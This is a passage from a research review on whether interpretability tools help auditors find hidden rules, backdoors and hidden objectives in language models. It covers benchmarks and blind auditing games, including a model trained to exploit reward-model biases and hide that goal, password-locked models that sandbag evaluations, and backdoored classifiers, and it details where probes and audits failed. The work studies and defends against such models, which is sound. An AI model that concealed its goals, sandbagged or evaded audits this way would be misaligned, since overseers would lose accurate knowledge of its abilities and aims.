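| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the models was the best method when they explained themselves truthfully, but it was slightly worse than having only the ten answers when they gave false reasons. Relevance patching, a form of gradient attribution that changes how scores pass back through the network's layers, was the best tool when models gave false reasons or no explanation. It raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when there was no explanation. The other white-box tools, apart from the plain gradient, added almost nothing or lowered accuracy.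 The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, which is too wide to rank the unhelpful tools reliably.

Relevance patching helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. With four-field rules, it raised the F1 score for finding fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An auditor who knows which fields matter still has to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine, and a four-field tree has 15 decision points.

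An auditor may also be able to get part of the gain without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten answers, and takes a vote among the rest. It reached 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching on the latter. The program had an advantage because it was built for decision trees, and a real auditor wouldn't know that every rule was one. Still, the language model evidently didn't use all the information in the ten answers, and the tools would add less to a better black-box auditor.

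The group also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. The agent tried 78 versions, including ones that used SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, and discarded most of them. The final version combined relevance patching with better prompts and automatically generated candidate rules. It raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%, but the agent didn't find a new source of information inside the models.

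### Task representation and decision computation

To explain why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues distinguished two things that a tool's output might reflect. Task representation is which fields the input contains and their values. Decision computation is which fields affect the answer.

They used the 80 car models without explanations and the five fields with two possible values each: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. For each query, they reduced each tool's output to one number per field. For the gradient methods, this was the total score of the words describing the field. For the logit lens, it was the score the model's layers gave to the field's name as a possible next word. For SAEs, it was the total activation of features whose descriptions mentioned the field.

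They then measured how much of the variation in these numbers they could explain using the field's identity alone, then after adding its value, and finally after adding whether the model's rule used the field. The last increase measures what the tool reveals about the decision beyond the field's identity and value.

| Tool | Identity of the field | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
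|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE, features weighted by rarity | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Differences between fields accounted for nearly half of the variation in the logit-lens scores, while whether the model used a field accounted for about 2%. Relevance patching showed the opposite pattern.

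The table below shows what an auditor might see if model 1 decided only by a car's condition and model 2 only by its drivetrain. Each score is the average that Zhong and colleagues report for that field when a rule does or doesn't use it.

| | Relevance patching: condition | Relevance patching: drivetrain | Logit lens: condition | Logit lens: drivetrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (uses condition) | 9.0 | 3.9 | −3.3 | −8.5 |
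| Model 2 (uses drivetrain) | 2.5 | 14.0 | −4.0 | −8.3 |

Relevance patching scores condition higher in model 1 and drivetrain higher in model 2, which is correct both times. The logit lens scores condition higher in both models, by 5.2 in model 1 and 4.3 in model 2. An auditor who used the logit lens on only one of the models would conclude that it relied on condition, which would be wrong for model 2.

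We can divide the variation in these four scores in the same way. For the logit lens, the average is −3.65 for condition and −8.4 for drivetrain, and this difference between fields accounts for 99% of the variation. The average is −5.8 for the fields the models use and −6.25 for the fields they ignore, which accounts for about 1%. For relevance patching, the difference between fields accounts for 12% of the variation, and the difference between used and ignored fields accounts for 84%. These shares are larger than those for the full data because averaging removes the variation between individual queries and models.

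The logit lens does respond slightly to the rule, since each field's score is a little higher when the model uses that field. An auditor with both models could compare their condition scores and find the difference of 0.7, though it would be hard to distinguish from noise. A tool that mostly reflects the task may therefore be more useful for comparing two models than for examining one.

SAE features failed for a similar reason. For one car, the active features included ones related to BMW and vehicle safety. The BMW feature was active because the car was a BMW, and would have been active whether or not the model used brand to decide. Even relevance patching was less clear on single inputs than on average. In one example, it gave condition a score of 7.85 and price a score of 6.82, although the model decided only by condition.

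The analysis depends on how the researchers turned each tool's output into a number. The logit lens output might contain information about the decision that the score of the field's name doesn't capture. But auditors who saw the tool's 50 highest-scoring words at every layer predicted no better than auditors who saw only the ten answers.

A more serious doubt is that some of the logit lens's poor performance may come from how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues found that the released Pando models they tested had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for general conversation, and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. They retrained 80 of the models with a less damaging method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule.

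Zhong and colleagues had tried something similar by mixing general text into the training data for models with one- to three-field rules. They concluded that it didn't help, but their results are less clear. With web text in the mix, auditors with the logit lens scored 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for auditors with only the ten answers. With instruction-following text, the logit lens was about one point worse than the answers alone. Each group had only 60 models, so the difference with web text may be noise. The gradient methods led or nearly led in every group, so their advantage is the most reliable result of the benchmark.

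### Controls with untrained networks

A more common way to check a tool is to run it on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

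The paper turns the control into a statistical test. Researchers run their method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and compare the scores. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

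Much of the information about grammar is already present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so these results do not show that the other layers of BERT lack it. A third experiment, which predicted the locations of places from their names, shows how the control can isolate what training added. The input representations of the names already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was far too large to be chance.

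Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature, and they scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which words had activated the feature.

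The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest. In the random networks, a feature could still respond reliably to one particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers also replaced each word's representation with fresh noise each time the word occurred.

Another measure did distinguish the trained model from the random versions. In the trained model's later layers, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts would. In the random versions, they responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues' result therefore undermines using high average description scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

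Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they gave the features random directions, kept those directions fixed or nearly fixed, and trained the rest of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, on an automatic test of how well descriptions written by a language model fit their features. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on how well single features tracked known concepts.

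*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the rest of each SAE was still trained on the model's activations, so the control doesn't remove all the effects of training.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. This is a bad sign for auditing, because a feature that matters only on unusual inputs is rare.

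Auditing tools, like saliency maps, need to pass a random-network control, but passing is far from sufficient. A tool that showed only which fields a Pando model had read could easily pass, because a random network would not have learned what the fields mean. The tool would still give nearly the same output for models with different rules. A second trained model that does the same task by another rule is a more informative control for an auditor.

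### Explanations that change when the rule does not

A tool can also make the opposite mistake and give different explanations of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which could easily suggest that the models handle the two differently.

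To check, they ran each circuit on words from the other frequency ranges. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The differences therefore came largely from the extraction, which has to choose among many interchangeable connections.

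To check that the test could detect a difference, the group also trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. In six networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same analysis then detected the difference. This makes the negative result for word frequency more credible, although the method could have missed small effects or differences within a single component.

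An auditor who extracts several circuits usually keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score. This score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output when everything outside the circuit receives replacement signals. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the better of two circuits of equal size gets the higher score. For most tasks, the paper defines the better circuit as the one that more often gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts. It uses the term "misranking" for cases where the worse circuit gets the higher faithfulness score.

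They compared circuits from four automated discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, as is usual, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. When the replacements were zeros, this happened in 41.2% of pairs overall.

The replacement signals seem to be part of the cause, since they put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full model. The researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

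When the replacements came from other prompts, however, the mistakes were usually small. On average, the preferred circuit matched the model's answers only one or two percentage points less often than the better one. Some disagreement between the two measures is also expected, because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions and the other measure compares only the final answers. The bigger problem for telling models apart is that both measures use ordinary prompts, so neither shows which circuit would correctly predict the model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

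*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how interventions can distinguish circuits that produce the same outputs. A network copies its input into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output. But if we set A to 0 while the input is 1, the circuit with only A predicts an output of 0, while the real network still outputs 1 because of B. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of all such interventions.

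### Checking whether a self-report can be trusted

In Pando, the best method depended on whether the model's explanations were truthful, which an auditor normally doesn't know. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for a way to tell from a model's internals whether its explanations are truthful, without reading the explanations.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to make choices for fictional characters. Each character has hidden preferences, expressed as weights on five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model learned only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how much weight it gives each attribute and compared its reply with the weights implied by its choices.

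The model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

The researchers built 32 pairs of models, starting one model in each pair from the earlier version and the other from the later version, and trained both on the same new character. Both models made the right choices, but only the one built on the later version described its choices accurately. For each model, the researchers used attribution to score how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They then measured how similar the two sets of scores were, where 1 means that the same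 parts matter in the same proportions.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The 38th layer was the most important for both tasks in the accurate models, while in the inaccurate ones it was the most important for reporting and the 49th was for choosing. In a supporting intervention, the researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

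This method avoids the problem that made the logit lens fail in Pando, because it compares two computations inside one model and doesn't depend on which attributes the model represents. But it is better at telling groups of models apart than at classifying individual models. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the others. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 82%. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate.

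The comparison also has few independent cases. All 32 accurate models were trained from one version of Qwen3-32B and all 32 inaccurate ones from an earlier version, so the similarity may partly reflect how long the starting model had been trained. The inaccurate models had not learned to describe themselves, whereas a model trained to give a false account, like a third of the models in Pando, might compute its real preferences in order to avoid revealing them. Its choices and reports could then share much of the same computation.

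## Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, the people using a tool don't know what they are looking for, unlike in most of the experiments described so far. The result therefore also depends on whether they notice the right clue, trust it and finish in time. Researchers reported three such games in 2025, and each included some tools that examine the models' internals.

### A model that tries to please reward models

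Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a language model with a hidden objective. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they call biases. One of these invented biases is that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes.

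They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on made-up blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described all 52 biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five as a test.

The only connection between the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models rate them highly. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to show the other five, but this model did. It also exploited new biases that it first read about during testing. "Do whatever reward models rate highly" therefore predicts its behaviour on new inputs better than a list of habits, so this is its goal by the operational definition.

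At first the model readily revealed its goal of getting a high score, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them had a sample of its training data, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

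Every successful team found the small part of the training data that discussed the biases. They could then read the full list in the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about reward-model biases. Before that, they had collected many behavioural clues. The model added chocolate to a sushi recipe and gave a vague reason about depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with text that looked like private planning, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

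### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

On the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. The tool displayed the training texts that activated each feature most strongly, and for one feature these texts were about reward-model biases.

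The feature might have become active only because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, rather than because the SAE had extracted information that the model withheld from its answers. To check, the researchers used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The search found the documents just as well without using the audited model. The training data alone would therefore probably have been enough for this team to win.

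The SAE did better in a follow-up test. An auditor might want to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette. A semantic search with the recipe as the query finds only other recipes. The SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and some about reward-model biases. The researchers turned the bias features on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. This connected the behaviour to its cause more directly than the data or the conversation would have.

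However, the people who ran this test knew the answer, and the features were easy to recognise because the training data discussed the biases explicitly. If a model learned a similar objective from rewards alone, there might be no such documents that auditors could trace a feature to. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

It is harder to say whether behaviour alone would have been enough. When the researchers gave the finished model an empty prompt and let it write freely, 2.4% of the texts revealed something about the biases, which they regard as an accident of how they trained it. An auditor would have to read a lot of text to find such a passage, but would not need access to the model's internals.

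### Tracing the objective through the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how the same model carries out its objective. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its features replace the network's neurons, which let them draw attribution graphs of the model's answers. They trained the transcoder on ordinary text and the made-up documents, but not on dialogues.

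One feature responded almost exclusively to text about the biases or the fictional study that reported them. The group then tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when the group presented them as dialogues between a human and an assistant, but in only one without the dialogue format. That one was a request for a poem, and one of the biases is about poems. Five other bias-related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain prompts.

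So this hidden objective leaves a trace in every conversation, even those that give the model no opportunity to exploit a bias. But the comparison was between two formats in one model. An auditor would also want to know how active the feature is in a model that was trained on the same documents but never learned to exploit the biases.

The group also suppressed the bias features. One of the five held-out biases is a preference for ending a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppression lowered the probability that the model would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model had listed some top law schools and was about to add an irrelevant remark. Without suppression, it told the user to call the emergency services (a held-out bias) in 42% of 50 samples and to vote (a trained bias) in 56%. With suppression, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

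The chocolate bias worked differently. When someone asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the bias features contributed only weakly to the answer "Chocolate". General features for recipes and herbs had stronger, direct connections to it. Training had apparently created both the general objective and a separate, fixed habit of mentioning chocolate, but suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

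An auditor is most likely to investigate the behaviours that stand out, which may be the ones that training reinforced directly. The held-out behaviours depend more on the objective, but an auditor doesn't know which ones they are. Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they started, and report that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

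### A replication with an open model

Outside researchers could not examine the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the same documents. They then trained it to prefer the answer in each pair that exploited more biases, again holding back five biases.

The new Llama model also exploited the held-out biases. It did less well on a stricter test, in which the prompt describes a new preference and attributes it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model whose goal is to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama, it grew only slightly and the confidence intervals largely overlapped,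 so there is less evidence that the Llama model has a general objective.

The group also tried a simpler method, training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers. This version exploited the trained biases more than the first version did, but the held-out biases less. The two versions are close to being a pair of models with similar trained behaviour and different goals, so comparing their internals would be a useful test. The group's SAE analysis covered only the first version, after further training to conceal its objective.

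That further training used an automated interrogator and reduced confessions to almost zero. It also made two methods that had partly worked on the original almost completely ineffective. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a third-person description of the assistant. They revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Claude, respectively, but almost nothing from Llama. This fits the finding by Szablewski and colleagues that a tool's success depends heavily on how a model organism was trained.

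The group still found evidence of the biases using a publicly available SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added unnecessary decimal places or recommended a film, and was also active on the documents about the biases.

In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so its usual meaning would not tell an auditor much. An auditor might still notice that one feature links several odd, seemingly unrelated habits. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether this clue would have led anyone to the objective.

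### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on these tests could seem safer than it is. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners reported a game about this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

The red team prepared five models. Two performed like a weaker model unless the input contained a secret password. With the password, each had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it was underperforming otherwise. The other three were benign and had to score within five points of the model they came from.

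The red team could also give any model odd behaviors unrelated to sandbagging, both to cause false alarms and to stop the auditors from winning just by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned. One of the sandbagging models shared its odd behaviors with a benign one, so the auditors couldn't use those behaviors to tell the two apart.

The auditors, called the blue team, knew what kind of fault to look for but not which models had it. They could compare each model with a small model known to be sound, but not with the other models under audit. They could not train the models until phase two. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each benign one, and give understandable evidence for each accusation. The table shows their overall estimates.

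| Model | What the red team had done | Estimate, phase one | Estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises; same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives and repeats multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model with inert layers added to make it look bigger | 95% | 95% |

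In phase one, after 160 person-hours, the team was right only about Oak. It called all three benign models sandbaggers and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. Calling all five models benign would have been right for three of them. The team was also partly lucky with Oak, because it was most suspicious of Oak's score on a test of general reasoning, where Oak was not sandbagging. The team's high estimates that models were sandbagging are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded giving a probability of at least 90% when an accusation was correct.

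The team relied mostly on behavioural evidence, which misled them. Yew looked bigger than the small reference model, so they expected it to be more capable and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was the reference model with extra layers. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers flagged its score of almost exactly 50% as suspicious. The team also tried many prompts to see whether any would raise a model's score, but these raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's.

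### Why the probes gave true and false signals

The team also trained probes to detect deception. They told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of activations apart. Then they ran the probe on the model's answers to the tests and averaged its score over each answer.

The probes worked on Cedar. Its probe scores were clearly higher than the reference model's on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers found that supplying the password lowered Cedar's scores, even after controlling for whether its answers were right. This suggests that the probe responded at least partly to the sandbagging itself. On noughts and crosses, however, the probe indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

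The probes also gave high scores to Baobab's double negatives and repeated options. A probe scores activations along a direction that separates its training examples, so anything else that moves the activations in that direction also raises the score. The training examples contained true and false statements. Three of the four options in a typical multiple-choice question are false, so a model that repeats them all writes false statements even when it answers honestly. This may be why repeating the options raised the scores.

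Averaging makes the two cases look alike. Suppose an honest answer has 100 words, of which 90 score 0.1 and 10 are part of double negatives and score 2.0. Its average is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 2.0) / 100 = 0.29, the same as that of a deceptive answer in which every word scores 0.29. These numbers are invented, but the blue team faced the same problem. They could see which words caused the high scores but had no reliable way to remove the effect and see what was left.

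Maple set off a different false alarm. To compare models, the team measured each model's test scores against its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. Maple's test scores looked high by this standard, but the difference disappeared when the team later used a larger and more varied set. A dishonest model could also exploit this kind of baseline by being deceptive in the supposedly harmless conversations too, which would make its test scores look normal by comparison.

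The probes failed on Oak. Their scores did not rise when the team told Oak to sandbag, so the team ignored the probes. In their commentary *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, remain unsure why the probes failed. Oak's double negatives should have added noise, but they don't obviously explain why the signal was missing.

The team would have given better answers in phase one if they had relied on the probes, but they didn't trust them enough. They had checked the probes on held-out examples and on models told to sandbag, but were still unsure whether the probes had learned to recognise deception. The researchers later found that studying more closely which words triggered the probes would have helped. An auditor therefore needs a way to check a tool on the model under investigation, as well as evidence that the tool works in general.

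### Training access and later analysis

In phase two, the team trained each model except Yew on a single correct answer from a test and looked for large gains. It ran out of time for Yew. Cedar's scores rose sharply, even on tests it had not been trained on. For example, training on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. The team now correctly identified Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, so it was right about two of the five models.

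The team failed on Oak more because it lacked time than because the method was flawed. It did not manage to train Oak on the hacking exercises, where later analysis found that training raised the score by about 35 points. Baobab would have been difficult even with more time, because training raised its score on the science questions by ten points although it was benign. Training requires access to the weights but doesn't interpret them, so it is in effect another behavioural test. It was the most successful method in the game.

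The researchers tried more white-box tools after the game, when they knew the answers. In Cedar and Oak, the most active SAE features included some about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might find suspicious. But the original, sound Llama model would have looked suspicious too, because its most active feature on the tests was about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request.

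They also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever made the models underperform. At the best noise level, scores averaged 1.09 times normal on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 times normal on other tasks. The difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a particular model.

Taylor and Bloom raise a more basic objection to their own design. A password-locked model performs better in some circumstances than in others, but so does a benign model that nobody has prompted well. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model and may not have represented themselves as holding back. If so, they had no intention to underperform for a probe to detect, and white-box tools might work better on a model that plans to deceive. This is plausible, so the game's negative result is weaker evidence about models that plan to deceive. It is still good evidence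 that harmless habits can produce false alarms.

### One sound network and one compromised one

The third game is the closest to a test of whether tools can tell apart two models that behave alike. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of models and asked them to identify the compromised one in each pair. The first of the game's six rounds used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object. In the compromised network's training data, 20% of the images had a red triangle in the corner and the label "truck". The networks' accuracy on ordinary images differed by 0.4% on average, but the triangle made the compromised network classify images as "truck" about 90% of the time.

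The auditors used several methods. Since each answer was a choice between two networks, guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct choices | Chance that guessing does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, numerical error | 11 of 15 | 6% |
| Crosscoder | 9 of 15 | 30% |
| Integrated Gradients, ablation by saliency map | 8 of 15 | 50% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 41 of 50 | 0.0003% |

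The auditors using Integrated Gradients seem to have relied on the method's numerical error, choosing the network for which it was larger and more variable. What the attribution maps highlighted had little to do with the result. The error arises because the attribution scores should add up to the change in output between a baseline and the image, but a computer sums gradients at only a limited number of points. A large error suggests that the output changes abruptly somewhere between the two, which may well be a side effect of learning a backdoor.

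Getting 11 out of 15 right is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If three independent methods were no better than guessing, at least one would get 11 or more right about one time in six. And the auditors appear to have chosen this measure because it matched the known answers.

For the ablation test, which did use the maps, the auditors removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly each network lost confidence in its answer, but the results were no better than chance. They also looked at maps of an image that contained the triangle. As with the hospital tags on the X-rays, the planted cue scored highest even in the sound network's map, although the scores were larger in the compromised network.

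A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two networks at once to separate the features they share from those that only one has. It worked poorly here, partly because the two networks had been trained separately from scratch, so their activations had little in common.

Adversarial perturbation worked much better. The auditors used the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that should push the network towards a chosen class. They expected the compromised network to be easier to push, and it was in 82% of the pairs. They then learned from a hint that class 9, trucks, made up 28% of the compromised network's training labels instead of the usual 10%. When they considered only pushes towards "truck", they identified the compromised network in all 50 pairs.

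As in Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks, the poisoned training had evidently left a trace on ordinary images, here in the gradients. But the altered images contained no visible triangle, so an auditor would know which network to reject without learning what the trigger was. A simpler test, which added random noise to the images instead of using gradients, was right 58% of the time.

The second round compared a network trained to resist adversarial images with one that was not. Perturbation correctly identified which was which, as expected, because the networks were deliberately made to differ in their resistance to perturbation.

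### The language-model rounds

The other four rounds used small language models. The auditors had only black-box access in the first of these and could examine the weights in the rest.

| Planted difference | What exposed it | What the internal tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Secret instructions with a user's (invented) personal details | Starting the model's reply as if it were writing private notes; no hint needed | No access |
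| False claims of cures for incurable diseases | Extra weights visible in one model's files; the auditors never identified the behaviour | Weak evidence from a crosscoder |
| Promotion of Tide, a laundry detergent | Conversation, after a hint about influencing consumers | An attention pattern linked Tide to an emoji; most other tools found nothing useful |
| Removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books | Comparing how probable the models found popular book titles, after a hint about missing literature | Weak evidence from a crosscoder |

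In the medical round, the extra weights were an accidental result of how the red team had trained one model. The auditors could tell immediately from these weights which model was compromised, but not what was wrong with it. They then received a hint to ask for a story about a girl with cancer. The compromised model almost always wrote a happy ending, but the auditors still did not work out that it was giving false medical advice.

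In the Tide round, the auditors discovered the promotion by talking to the model and noticed that emojis seemed to prompt mentions of the brand. They then found that one attention head in the last layer responded differently to an emoji in the two models. The difference was fairly weak, but it helped them refine the hypothesis they already had and write prompts that reliably produced advertisements. They learned nothing useful from probes, gradients or a search for unusual weights, and a crosscoder feature for passive verbs led them to look for a trigger that did not exist.

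Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that the methods that worked on image classifiers mostly didn't work on language models, where the auditors usually needed a hint about the planted behaviour. Because each round had only one pair, the researchers could not measure how often any method succeeds.

### Comparing the three games

The teams had different tasks, so their success rates are not comparable. Anthropic's teams had to find an unknown explanation, which nobody could do by guessing, while the sandbagging team had to decide whether a known fault was present. Taylor and Bloom describe the second task as weighing evidence for a hypothesis fixed in advance rather than choosing among hypotheses.

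| | Reward-pleasing model | Sandbagging | Paired image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1, with a fault | 5, of which 2 had a fault | 15 to 50 pairs, with one fault per pair |
| Benign controls | None | 3, two of them with odd habits | One in every pair |
| Hints | One of the 52 behaviours | The kind of fault | Exactly one model is compromised; later, facts about its training data |
| Auditing teams | 4 | 1 | 1 |

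Anthropic's game included no benign model, so its results could not be used to estimate how often its methods would raise a false alarm. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model and had to find out what. If they had examined a benign model, they might have found a suspicious feature in it too, as the researchers in the sandbagging game did with the original Llama.

Some of the paired classifiers were sound, but the auditors always had to accuse exactly one of the two. Scores on pairs therefore don't show how often an auditor given a single model would wrongly accuse it. Only the sandbagging game measured this directly, and the team wrongly accused all three benign models in phase one and two of them in phase two.

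The hints also affected how useful the internal tools were. Knowing that trucks were overrepresented turned a good detector into a perfect one for that set of pairs. In the language-model rounds, the auditors often learned from a hint what to talk about, and then they no longer needed the internal tools.

The samples are too small to show precisely how often human teams succeed. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. Anthropic's game also doesn't establish that access to training data made the difference, although the way the teams solved it makes this likely. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

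Larger samples are hard to get with human auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) points out that auditors have to be available and cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Language models can replace them, because each new run starts without any memory of the last.

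## Automated auditors on models with implanted behaviours

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic had an AI investigator audit the Claude model that tries to please reward models. The investigator is a language model that plans and carries out an audit by itself. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this agent and two others. Like some of the human teams, the investigator could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. Bricken and colleagues report that it won the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when they pooled the findings of many runs. The human teams had done better, but an agent can audit the same model hundreds of times.

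Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and 88% of its tests measured the intended behaviour. The last agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had implanted in test models.

Repeatable audits also let researchers measure how much a tool helps, by running the same auditor with and without it.

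### Models that keep a secret

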